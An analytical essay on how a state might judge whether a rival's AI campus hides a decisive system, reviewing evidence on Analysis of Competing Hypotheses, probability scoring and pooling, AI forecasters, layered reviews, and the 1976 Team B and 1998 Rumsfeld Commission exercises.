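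| Tribe | Share of population | Probability given the 12 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

Nine of the 25 analysts with ACH training (36%) chose Conda, as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer (33%). Random guessing would score 25%.

ACH did change how people worked. Twenty of the trained analysts considered how well each fact distinguished the tribes, against eight of the untrained. Fifteen checked whether their conclusion would survive a change in their assumptions, against one. But only three of the trained analysts used the base rates, against 13 of the untrained. ACH has no step for base rates, which were needed to get this task right. Dividing each final probability by the tribe's share of the population shows how strongly the 12 facts favoured that tribe. The result is 1.6 for Acanda (8 / 5) and about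 1.5 for Conda (46 / 30). The facts fitted the two tribes about equally well, and Conda was the better answer only because it had six times as many people.

A has no comparable base rate, because no register of past campuses records how many hid a decisive system. But A does know that there are many commercial data centres. An analyst who fills in the matrix without taking this into account may give far too much weight to the hypothesis of a secret push.

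The trial also shows how hard it is to get people to follow the method. Only five of the 25 trained analysts relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as they had been taught, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. Dhami and colleagues consider adding up both sides better than the official rule because it uses all the information. The trained analysts also proposed 68 indicators to watch for, but 27 of these could have pointed either way depending on the circumstances.

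The groups were too small to rule out a gain or loss in accuracy of 20 percentage points. They also differed less than intended, because 14 of the untrained analysts drew an ACH-style table without any instruction. A fair conclusion is that half a day's training produced no visible benefit on a well-defined problem, and that a large benefit is unlikely.

### Other experiments and reviews

Earlier trials gave mixed results. Artner and colleagues describe two experiments with structured hypothesis testing that the Joint Military Intelligence College reported in 2000. Analysts became markedly more accurate in one and hardly improved in the other. In 2004 the Mitre Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, found that ACH reduced confirmation bias only in people with no intelligence background. According to Dhami and colleagues, that experiment had 24 participants, and the professionals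 had shown less bias to begin with.

In experiments published in 2024, researchers gave 161 staff and students at a British university the same kind of evidence in one of three forms: Heuer's table, a table with the hypotheses down the side, or plain text. People who saw the hypotheses down the side were the least likely to rely only on supporting evidence. Heuer's table showed no advantage over plain text.

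The researchers then tested 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets who saw the evidence in Heuer's table. About two-thirds weighed evidence on both sides, 19% relied only on supporting evidence and 15% relied only on contradicting evidence. Nearly all of those who weighed both sides changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, but only three of the nine who relied only on contradicting evidence, as ACH instructs, changed theirs.

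This suggests that professionals suffer less from confirmation bias than the designers of ACH feared. But the Dutch analysts had no stake in the answer. Someone who has told a president for two years that B is building a decisive system has a reputation to defend, and may treat contrary evidence differently.

A more flexible method may work better than a fixed sequence of steps. *Flexible versus structured support for reasoning* (Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues, 2021) compared people reasoning unaided, people following a typical technique in a fixed order, and people using TRACE, a web-based method that let them move between steps as they liked. The TRACE users reasoned best. The participants were American graduates recruited online, and the researchers graded the quality of their reasoning, which does not guarantee that their conclusions were true.

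Coulthart's review is more favourable to ACH than the British trial was. It covered research on 12 techniques, using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, and found moderate to strong evidence for three: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. Coulthart also concluded that weighing the evidence seems to matter more than looking for evidence that disproves a hypothesis, and his own experiment with 21 graduate students supported this. The finding supports part of ACH but undermines its most distinctive rule, which is to look for disproving evidence. It is also consistent with the behaviour of the British analysts, who ignored that rule.

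Together, the six published experiments that test ACH most directly show little or no benefit to the quality of judgment, and some harm, though parts of the method may help. They are better evidence on whether analysts should trust the matrix than Coulthart's wider survey of the literature, because they test the method itself. None of them involved an AI site, an opponent trying to deceive or a decision to use force.

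### Language models and the matrix

A language model could fill in A's table within minutes, suggest explanations the team had missed, and recalculate the result with each piece of evidence removed in turn. It might also apply one scoring rule throughout, which people find hard; only one of the 25 trained analysts in the British trial did so.

It is unclear whether a model's judgments would be good enough. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes CyberThreat-Eval, a test in which Chen and colleagues had models carry out three stages of an analyst's work: sorting 488 articles about cyber threats, following leads through 55 web pages, and drafting a report that named the likely attacker and gave a level of confidence. The models sorted the articles adequately but did worse at each later stage, and none reached a standard that analysts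 would accept in complex cases. The results are relevant here because naming a hacker, like identifying the purpose of a campus, requires inferring a hidden fact from ambiguous traces. But the models tested included some from the generation of GPT-4, which newer systems have far surpassed, and the test did not ask them to follow ACH.

*What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (2026) comes closer to testing whether the steps themselves help a model. The researchers gave language models ten documents and asked them to identify possible terrorist plots. In one approach the models worked freely, and in the other they had to produce a series of intermediate analyses. Untrained people recruited online served as the human comparison. The researchers scored the models on whether they found the relevant facts and proposed the hypotheses in an answer key. A has no answer key, and the correct hypothesis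 may be one that nobody has written down.

Using a model would also create new risks for A. Ten copies of one model that agree about B's campus are not ten independent opinions. B could plant documents for the model to read. If the model comes from a company that gains when A fears B, using it could reintroduce the conflict of interest that A tried to keep out of its analysis. A could reduce these risks by having people fill in the table first and using the model to search for omissions.

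### The value of an audit trail and shared discussion

Defenders of the techniques reply that accuracy in a laboratory is the wrong test, because analysts usually work in groups and the experiments mostly tested individuals working alone on invented problems. A written matrix can show a group where its members disagree. Two of A's analysts might argue for a week over whether B is dangerous, then find that they agree on six rows of the table and differ only on whether B planted the intercepted messages, which they can investigate. The matrix also leaves an audit trail, so someone who was not in the room can see how the team reached its conclusion. Reviewers of the Belgrade target never learned how the officer had located the building, and such a record might have prompted them to ask.

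Dhami and colleagues reply that their tidy task should have favoured ACH, and that they see no reason for it to work better on messy problems. Their trial also casts doubt on whether the ACH matrix is a reliable audit trail. Nine of the 25 trained analysts reached a final conclusion that did not match the judgments in their own matrix, so a reviewer reading those matrices would have been checking reasoning that did not produce the answer. All 16 untrained analysts whose working the researchers could check gave conclusions that matched it.

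There is little evidence on shared discussion. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment by Convertino and others in which nine groups of three students used a collaborative version of ACH. All the groups showed confirmation bias, and it was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. Since every group used ACH, the experiment cannot show whether they would have done worse without it. Coulthart found that face-to-face collaboration makes people less creative but that conflict tends to improve analysis. If so, A's analysts should list their hypotheses separately before they meet to debate them.

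*Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* reports a study of the kind that defenders want. Groups of professional analysts wrote reports on a shared platform using a technique called Contending Analyses, and the researchers compared these with reports that the analysts wrote using their organisations' normal methods. The study measured how well the analysts reasoned, but according to *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, the link between good reasoning and accurate judgment is an assumption behind the official American standards. A trial for A's purposes would therefore have to measure both. It would also need several graders for each report, since individual graders often disagree when they apply those standards.

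Artner and colleagues propose comparing groups that use a technique with groups that do not. Such a trial could test the defenders' claims directly. Organisers would give teams of working analysts a real case whose answer became known later, such as a secret weapons site, with the names disguised and one false report planted in the evidence. Half the teams would be assigned to use ACH. Fresh reviewers would then read either the matrix or an ordinary written assessment and look for the weak point. If the reviewers with the matrix caught the false report more often, the audit trail would be worth having even if ACH did not make the original teams more accurate. If they did no better, A's analysts should probably spend that time looking for another source instead.

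## Numerical probabilities and pooled judgments

The British analysts who gained little from ACH training also gave a probability for each tribe. Simple arithmetic on those probabilities improved their accuracy far more than the training did. State A can do this only if its analysts give probabilities as numbers.

Describing odds in words can also mislead readers. In 1961 American military reviewers put the odds of success for the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba at about 30%, but the report that reached President Kennedy said only that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took as encouragement. David Gray, the general who wrote the report, had meant "not too good". According to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, he later thought that his wording had contributed to the blunder, which numbers might have prevented.

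### How to score a forecast

Suppose A's analysts write that there is a "real possibility" that B will move its leading researchers to a military site by June. They can say that they gave warning if B does, or that they never called it likely if B does not. Neither outcome can show that they were wrong, so they cannot learn from it. If they instead write 70%, and give numerical probabilities for many other events, someone can compare those probabilities with how often the events happened.

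The event has to be precise too. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) give an invented passage, modelled on real intelligence reports, warning that one armed group "might seek to confront" another. To make this testable, they asked whether fighting between the groups would kill at least 100 people within a week before a set date. Many real forecasts are just as imprecise. Of the 3,622 Canadian intelligence forecasts examined in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), 1,609 used language too vague for the researchers to assign a probability.

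A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score measures the error in each forecast as the square of the difference between the probability, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Imagine two analysts who forecast the same ten events, seven of which happen. One says 70% every time, and her average score is

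(7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21

Suppose two analysts forecast ten events, seven of which happen. One gives every event a 70% chance. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't. The other gives 90% to the seven that happen and 10% to the three that do not. His Brier score is 0.01, close to the perfect score of zero, although he is slightly underconfident. A's leaders need analysts who are calibrated and can also tell the dangerous campus from the harmless one.

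### Correcting and pooling fifty analysts

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, tested two ways of improving probabilities that analysts had already given. They used the 50 analysts' answers to the tribe problem and measured how far each analyst's four probabilities were from the correct ones. Analysts who used ACH were off by 26 percentage points on average and the others by 21, a difference that could be due to chance. Random numbers would have been off by 33.

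The ACH group was much better at judging which facts were useful, but this did not make its probabilities any more accurate.

Many of the answers were incoherent. The captive belonged to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. On average they added up to 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. When the researchers asked only whether he came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the two answers added up to almost exactly 100%. People tend to assign too much total probability when they judge each of several possibilities separately.

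The researchers corrected this by replacing each analyst's figures with the nearest set that added up to 100%. If an analyst gave 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which total 120%, they took five points off each to get 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This used no new evidence, yet it cut the average error by 35%, from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected figures of all 50 analysts then reduced the error to 9 points, 61% below its original level. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three analysts.

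The 61% fall in error somewhat overstates the benefit of pooling the analysts' judgments. When the researchers averaged randomly generated answers, the error fell by a comparable amount, because averaging pulls extreme figures towards the middle, and middling figures were fairly accurate in this problem. Someone who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have been off by only 13.5 points, less than the average analyst even after correction. The pooled analysts did better still. Pooling also helped them rank the tribes correctly, which it did not do for the random answers, so it must have brought out some real knowledge.

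A could make the same correction in a minute. Suppose an analyst puts the secret push at 65%, commercial training at 45%, and serving customers and exaggeration at 20% each. These total 150%, and taking 12.5 points off each brings the total to 100% and lowers the secret push to 52.5%. If A's leaders had asked only about the secret push, they would have heard 65% and thought they had passed their 60% strike threshold.

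Averaging can hide a disagreement that leaders need to know about. If half the analysts say 10% and half say 90%, the average is 50%, which none of them believes. Leaders should see the range of estimates as well as the average. The range was wide before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden.

### How accurate real forecasts have been

Most intelligence agencies do not track how accurate their forecasts are (Mandel and Irwin, 2021, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*). Canada is an exception. Between 2005 and 2011, a group of Canadian government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts in internal drafts. For *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes had outside experts check 1,514 of these forecasts against what happened.

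The analysts did well. They were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. Assigning every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.24. Their main fault was underconfidence, especially on hard or important questions. Mandel and Barnes could correct most of it by making the probabilities more extreme, for example changing 75% to 90%.

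The same correction turned 90% into certainty. That may be harmless across 1,500 forecasts, but A's leaders should not order an attack because a formula has removed the doubt their analysts expressed. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to study their own records before copying the correction.

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, replied that the questions may have been easy. Political experts had forecast poorly in Philip Tetlock's earlier research, but many of those forecasts looked five years ahead or more, whereas 96% of the Canadian ones covered less than a year. The 2017 study of Canadian forecasts found that analysts were as accurate on the key judgments at the front of their reports as on the rest, and that their success did not depend on near-certain cases. These findings answer part of the objection, but not the point that the Canadian forecasts covered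 shorter periods.

From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, ran forecasting tournaments in which five university teams competed to find the best ways of collecting and combining forecasts from many people. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, it beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA (2017) reported that averaging the forecasters with the best records worked better than relying on any one of them.

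It is less clear that these methods beat professional analysts with access to secrets. AI Impacts repeats a claim that the project outperformed the intelligence agencies' classified prediction market by 25 or 30%, but Tetlock and Mellers say only that its forecasts were "reportedly" more accurate than the agencies' own, and cite a newspaper column. Stastny and Lehner compared the classified market, in which analysts bet points on events, with 41 intelligence reports. On 99 questions, the market was closer to the truth by an average of 11 percentage points. But the reports contained few numbers, so five other analysts read them and guessed what probability each one implied. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, reexamined the data and found that these readers' own forecasts, which they made alone, were about as accurate as the market's (Brier scores of 0.194 and 0.188). The market's measured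 advantage may therefore reflect errors in the readers' guesses about the reports rather than in the reports themselves.

### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems can now answer many forecasting questions about as well as the best people. ForecastBench, a test run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of these systems, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets. The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters last took part in 2024 and have not answered the questions given to newer systems.

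Metaculus, a forecasting platform, put the same 99 questions to ten professional forecasters and a team of the strongest AI bots from January to April 2026. The bot team's score against the professionals was −1.25, where zero means equal, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025 the score had been −20. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still finished above every bot. Then on 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, for the first time (Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

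A could therefore get a competent forecast of, say, B's chip imports in minutes. But many test questions come with a market price or crowd estimate that a system can start from. On 400 past questions from ForecastBench, *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* found only one AI method that did significantly better than a baseline that repeated the crowd's estimate where there was one. A system forecasting what is happening inside B's campus would have no public market price to start from.

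A's leaders also need answers to conditional questions, such as the chance that B's project stops if A strikes, which is *q* in the threshold formula. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The staff expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse at these questions than top superforecasters.

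Forecasters have been unusually bad at predicting AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it year after year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous unsolved problems in mathematics, that year, and the blog counts this forecast among their failures. Some experts think the mistakes are related and form a single run that may not continue. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from how often something happened in the past, works badly in a field that changes this fast. In either case, A could not assume that a forecaster with an excellent record on elections would be right about B's laboratory, and the past errors suggest that forecasters would be more likely to miss a real danger than to raise a false alarm.

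### A single event with no track record

Forecasting records come from questions that people can ask often and settle soon, but a decisive AI breakthrough would happen at most once. If A's analysts put its probability at 20% and it happens, their Brier score is 0.64. That single result can't show whether the estimate was sound, because about one in five of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 20% do happen.

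If A bombs the campus, it may never get even that one result, because nobody will know what the project would have become. A result can also mislead when nothing happens. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of a question about whether Chinese and Japanese forces will have a fatal clash by a certain date. If they do not, the forecasters who gave high probabilities lose points, even if the two sides nearly started shooting.

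The score also treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Tetlock and Mellers write that analysts "who were only wrong once and missed World War III" should not expect public acclaim. For A, a false alarm could start a war and a missed alarm could end the country's independence, so an average score over hundreds of routine questions is a poor guide to whom to trust on this one.

A can still ask its analysts narrower questions whose answers it will soon know, such as whether the campus will draw more than a stated amount of power in March, or whether the company will release its new model by the summer. The analysts' scores would show who understands B's AI industry and who habitually exaggerates. The scores would be weaker evidence about who can judge whether a system no one has yet built would overpower A.

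### What repeated checks are worth

A government that distrusts a single estimate will usually add more checks. Suppose A puts every alarm through three reviews, each of which catches half of all false alarms, and drops an alarm if any review rejects it. If the reviews err independently, the share of false alarms that gets through is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

If all three miss the same ones, 50% get through, and the second and third reviews have added nothing except reassurance.

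Reviews also reject some real alarms. If an alarm must pass three reviews and each wrongly rejects 10% of real alarms, independent reviews let through 73% of them (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), while reviews that make identical mistakes let through 90%. If 20 of every 100 alarms are real and each review lets through half of the false ones, independent reviews let through about 15 real alarms and 10 false ones, while identical reviews let through 18 real and 40 false.

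| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms that get through | 12.5% | 50% |
| Real alarms that survive | 73% | 90% |
| Chance that a surviving alarm is real | 59% | 31% |

A president who hears that the warning about B's campus has passed three reviews may assume that the first column applies when the second is closer to the truth. The president would then think the warning almost meets the 60% threshold, although it is more than twice as likely to be false as true.

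A could dismiss fewer real alarms by requiring only two of the three reviews to confirm an alarm. If the reviews' errors were independent, 97% of real alarms would then pass, but so would half of the false ones.

Real reviews fall somewhere between the two columns. A could estimate where its own fall by giving the reviewers old cases with known answers and counting how often they fail to catch the same false alarms. Shared errors also limit pooling, since averaging cancels only the errors that analysts do not share. If B planted the intercepted messages about a training run, three reviewers who read them will probably all be fooled. A would do better to give one reviewer only the satellite images and power records, much as American officials kept the location of al-Kibar from their outside expert.

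## The 1976 Team B exercise

In 1976 the US government tried competitive analysis on one of its most important intelligence documents, the yearly estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. It gave outside experts the secret evidence its own analysts were using, had them write rival papers, and compared the results. The best-known group, and the one usually meant by "Team B", was a panel on Soviet objectives led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. The panel found real faults in the official analysts' reasoning, but its own warnings mostly proved too alarming. State A could easily get the same mixed result if it asked a second team to study State B's campus.

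### A complaint about complacency

The CIA and the other intelligence agencies wrote the estimate together. It affected the defence budget and American positions in arms talks, both contentious because Washington was pursuing détente, a relaxation of tension with Moscow. Critics thought the agencies had for years understated the Soviet build-up.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders who reviewed the agencies' work, took up the complaint. On 8 August 1975 its chairman, the retired admiral George Anderson, handed President Ford a letter about the previous year's estimate. *Letter to Mr. President from George W. Anderson Jr.* (1975) called the estimate "seriously misleading". The analysts had judged it extremely unlikely that, within ten years, the Soviets would believe they could attack without suffering devastating retaliation. Anderson thought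 the evidence for this judgment was conflicting and often flimsy. Experts disagreed about how accurate Soviet missiles were, and he complained that the analysts had simply averaged the best and worst cases.

Anderson wanted separate teams to analyse the questions that mattered most to leaders. He also suggested that the agencies write two opposing papers, one making the best case that the country faced a serious problem and the other the best case that it did not. The objectives panel was later assigned only the first case.

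Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state and national security adviser, was lukewarm. According to the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*, he told Ford that morning that the board was "overdoing the strategic estimate a bit", though he agreed that the estimates could be better. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted and, with the unanimous support of the agency heads, proposed that the board first examine the estimate they were then writing. The board found weaknesses in that one too, and asked again in April 1976. By then George H. W. Bush, the future president, had replaced Colby. He wrote "Let her fly!!" on a note asking him to approve the ground rules.

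### The rules of the contest

Leo Cherne, who had succeeded Anderson as chairman, sent Bush twelve rules. In outline, Cherne's *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board* describes this procedure:

1. The agencies would write their estimate as usual, as "Team A".
2. Three B teams would each study one issue, with access to all the information the government had on it.
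3. The two sides would draft separately, on the same timetable, and then exchange drafts.
4. They would meet to defend their evidence and reasoning, without trying to agree.
5. Each side could revise its draft and would then comment in writing on the other's.
6. The agency heads would discuss the whole package, and selected readers would receive the B teams' papers with the official estimate.
7. A panel of senior readers would review the experiment.

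Much of this was sensible. Separate drafting kept one side from anchoring the other, and the ban on compromise let readers see the disagreements. But none of the twelve rules required the members of a B team to hold different views. They had to be experts with security clearances who had no part in writing the estimate.

Two of the B teams took technical questions, the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the strength of Soviet air defences. The third was Pipes's panel. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) openly states that the organisers deliberately picked analysts known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Members of the advisory board that had made the original complaint helped to select them. The panel had at most twelve weeks, which Pipes and his colleagues admitted was too short.

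The two sides met formally three times. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which investigated the exercise and reported in 1978, criticised the agencies for sending relatively junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents. It also found that garbled, one-sided accounts had leaked to the press against the orders of both Bush and Cherne, but it never learned who was responsible. In December 1976 the New York Times carried a claim that the challenge had turned the official estimate around "180 degrees", but the committee found this to be false.

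### What the objectives panel argued

Pipes's panel accused the official analysts above all of mirror-imaging, or assuming that an adversary thinks as they do. American intelligence on the Soviet Union came mainly from satellites and listening devices, which could show how many missiles the Soviets had but not what they wanted them for. According to Team B, the analysts had filled this gap with American ideas. Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the analysts assumed that Soviet leaders did too and would stop building missiles once they had enough to deter an attack.

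The panel gave more weight to "soft" evidence, such as Soviet military writings and leaders' speeches. From this it concluded that Moscow sought world dominance, believed it could fight and win a nuclear war, and was building forces for that purpose. It thought the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983. It also complained that the agencies assessed each Soviet weapon separately and so missed the combined effect of many programmes.

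Team B's criticism of the analysts' methods was better than its alternative estimate. Soviet leaders could think differently from Americans without expecting to win a nuclear war. Military officers in any country write about how to win wars because that is their job, so their manuals are weak evidence of what political leaders would risk.

*The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (CIA, 1977) is an assessment of the panel's work that a staff group within the intelligence community drafted in February 1977. The reviewers accepted the charge of mirror-imaging and agreed that the agencies had put too little effort into understanding Soviet thinking, partly because their readers kept asking for hard facts. But they found that the panel had "asserted, not documented" its own view. They also doubted its suggestion that analysts had sometimes played down the Soviet build-up to suit détente, and thought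 ordinary analytical mistakes explained the errors. Because the reviewers worked for the institutions the panel had criticised, their concessions are more persuasive than their objections.

Another problem was the panel's task, which was to find out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the agencies believed. Able people who already hold a view can nearly always make a good case for it. Suppose A recruits a panel of alarmed experts who would report a good case 95% of the time if B's project were dangerous and 90% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so the panel's report should raise A's estimate from 20% only to 21%. If the same panel reported that it could not make a good case, the ratio would be 0.05 / 0.10 and the estimate should fall to 11%, so A would learn more from that report than from the one it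 expected.

### The submarine detector that nobody had seen

The panel's least convincing argument concerned submarines. The United States relied on its nuclear-missile submarines to survive a Soviet attack and retaliate, because the Soviet navy could not find them in the open ocean. The usual way to find a submarine is to listen for it, and Soviet listening equipment was poor. Soviet scientists were also studying other methods, such as detecting a submarine's wake or magnetic disturbance, but the official analysts thought the Soviets had little chance of success within ten years.

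Team B pointed out that the Soviets had spent heavily on this research since the mid-1960s and that Americans understood little of the technology. Given that effort, it found the absence of a working system "difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some such systems.

The spending was a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but the absence of a visible system was not. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% chance that a working detector exists. If it does, there is an 80% chance that the Soviets have hidden it so well that American intelligence sees nothing. If it does not exist, American intelligence will see nothing anyway. Having seen nothing, the analyst should lower the estimate:

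(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1) = 8%

Even if secrecy were perfect, finding no evidence of a hidden system would leave the estimated probability that one exists at 10%. Finding no evidence cannot raise that estimate, because it is at least as likely when no system exists as when one is hidden.

The panel was more careful in its conclusion, claiming only that the chance of Soviet success was "not zero". It recommended that scientists with no stake in the outcome fully review the evidence. This was good advice, and the organisers should have applied it to the panel too.

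A's officials could reason the same way about the campus. They know that B spends enormous sums on AI, and they have seen no decisive system. One of them may argue that B must therefore be hiding one. But *p* should already account for the spending, and seeing no such system can't raise *p*.

### How the forecasts turned out

Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst and diplomat who took part in the 1970s arms talks, later compared the panel's claims with what happened. The table draws on his *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* and on the panel's text. The Backfire was a medium-range bomber that the panel thought could reach the United States if it refuelled in the air.

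| Subject | Objectives panel, 1976 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | Perhaps 500 by early 1984 | 235 |
| SS-16, a mobile intercontinental missile | Programme would continue apace | Soviets deployed none |
| SS-20, a shorter-range missile | Soviets could easily convert it to intercontinental range | They converted none |
| Mobile defence against missiles | Soviets would field one | They did not |
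| New submarine detectors | Possibly already in service | The threat did not appear |
| Military spending | Civilian economy unlikely to restrain strategic forces | Moscow had just slowed its spending and did not speed it up for nine years |

Garthoff goes a little too far when he concludes that virtually all of the panel's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong, and that its corrections always made the danger look greater. The panel hedged some of its claims, and Moscow may have been able to convert its SS-20s even though it never did. Only the Backfire forecast included both a number and a date, so it is the clearest failure. Still, if the panel's mistakes had been random, some should have understated the threat.

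Garthoff is harder to dispute on the largest question. The panel thought that within ten years the Soviets might expect enough military superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly. Ten years later, the Soviet government could no longer afford to compete with the United States, and Mikhail Gorbachev was offering deep cuts in nuclear weapons.

### The official estimates had erred both ways

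The advisory board had good reason to complain about the agencies' forecasting record. Garthoff shows that for much of the 1960s the agencies badly underestimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviets would build. In 1964 they forecast 400 to 700 by mid-1970, but the Soviets had 1,371 by then. Even Air Force intelligence, which usually gave the highest figures, expected no more than 900. The analysts had assumed that Moscow would be satisfied with a modest force for deterrence, although the United States was deploying more than 1,000 such missiles for that purpose. This is the best evidence for the panel's charge that the agencies misunderstood Soviet motives.

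But in the 1950s the agencies had overestimated Soviet forces. They projected 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but the Soviets never had more than 150, plus about 50 that they used as tankers. In December 1957 the agencies forecast up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, when the Soviets had four. Satellite photographs exposed that error, and the analysts then overcorrected.

Pipes's panel may have arrived just as analysts were correcting the official estimates. The panel conceded that the estimates had become more realistic over the previous two years, and Garthoff judges that from this period on they generally overstated the Soviet threat. Any government that creates a second team in response to past mistakes runs this risk, because complaints take years to build up and the regular analysts may have corrected themselves by the time leaders act. A second team that pushes in the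 same direction can then make the estimate worse.

### The Senate's verdict and the senators who differed

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought the idea of an outside review was legitimate. It found that the two technical panels had done the most useful work, with real exchange between the two sides. The panel on Soviet objectives had little such exchange, and the committee concluded that its membership had made its result "predetermined". The committee also found that the exercise had wrongly portrayed the agencies as doves, although their analysts held a wide range of views. It criticized the official estimate too, considering its discussion of Soviet objectives too brief to be useful.

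The committee did not try to decide who was right, so its praise for the technical panels was about how they worked. Garthoff lists missile accuracy, the subject of one of these panels, among the things Team B overestimated. The technical discussions may have gone better because the questions were narrower or because the members were less alike, but one exercise cannot show why.

Three senators added their own views. Gary Hart, a Democrat, called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. He rejected the argument that dissenters needed a new outlet, because every agency could already record its disagreement and the Defense Department had more people working on the official estimate than the CIA did.

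Daniel Patrick Moynihan, also a Democrat, defended the choice of members. He argued that the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been so misleading, so it was reasonable to ask people who disagreed with them. He wrote that a similar exercise in 1962 might have recruited analysts who had doubted the supposed Soviet lead in missiles. The Republican Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody could judge the quality of two estimates without asking which was more accurate. He wanted more such contests, in which separate teams each made their best case.

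Moynihan was right that critics are good at finding mistakes in an existing record. But the panel also wrote a new estimate of Soviet aims, and its one-sidedness was a serious defect in that work. Moynihan proposed judging the rival arguments by how well they explained and predicted events, which is close to Wallop's test of accuracy. In 1978 the panel could still do well on such a test because the missile forecasts of the 1960s had been so poor, but its own forecasts have since proved inaccurate.

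The panel still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B* credits it with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat and argues that mirror-imaging continues to distort American assessments. The claim about mirror-imaging is plausible, and the intelligence community's own reviewers accepted that it was a problem in the 1960s. The claim about the panel's influence is doubtful. According to Garthoff, the panel had little effect on later estimates, and where they moved toward its views, they did so because of new evidence. The institute reprints much of the panel's introduction but omits the sentence about how the organisers selected its members, which is what readers most need to know to judge the panel.

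### The Rumsfeld Commission

In 1998 another outside group, with a better mix of people, challenged the agencies. This was a commission on missile threats that Congress had set up under Donald Rumsfeld, Ford's defence secretary during the Team B exercise. Its nine members included Paul Wolfowitz, who had sat on the advisory panel for Pipes's team, but also the physicist Richard Garwin, a prominent sceptic of missile defence. The agencies' official estimate in 1995 was that no new country would, within 15 years, have a missile able to reach the mainland United States. The commissioners unanimously concluded that North Korea or Iran could build one within about five years of deciding to, perhaps with little warning.

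Six weeks later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan, which surprised many American analysts and made the commission look prescient. But North Korea did not flight-test an intercontinental missile until 2017. The official estimate was closer on the date, while the commission was right that the programme was more advanced than the agencies had thought. The commission's five-year figure is almost impossible to check, because it counts from a decision that outsiders cannot observe. People as different as Garwin and Wolfowitz signed the report, so their agreement was more impressive than agreement among Pipes's colleagues. But they too had answered a question about what a rival could do rather than what it would do.

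### A second team for State B's campus

A can't use Team B's record to estimate how often a second opinion about an AI project would be wrong. Team B was a single exercise on weapons that satellites could count, and no leader was waiting for its report to decide on an attack. The mistakes officials made in organising it are more relevant to AI, because they would spoil a review of almost any subject.

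The first was to let the people who had complained help choose the team. Suppose ten qualified experts privately put *p* at 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 40%, 65% and 75%. Their average is 27%. If an official who favours a strike picks the three most worried, then before they have seen any evidence their average is already 60%, which is A's threshold for bombing. A could instead ask each candidate for a sealed estimate and choose members from across the range. A could also compare these estimates with the members' later ones to see how far the evidence had changed each person's mind.

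The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wanted balanced panels, while Wallop wanted teams of advocates. A can use both if it gives them different jobs. One small team would argue for the highest estimate the evidence could support and another for the lowest, as Anderson had suggested in 1975. Neither would give a probability. A third panel with mixed views would read both papers, question both teams and estimate *p*. A's leaders should not average the advocates' positions, because these reflect the teams' assignments as much as the evidence.

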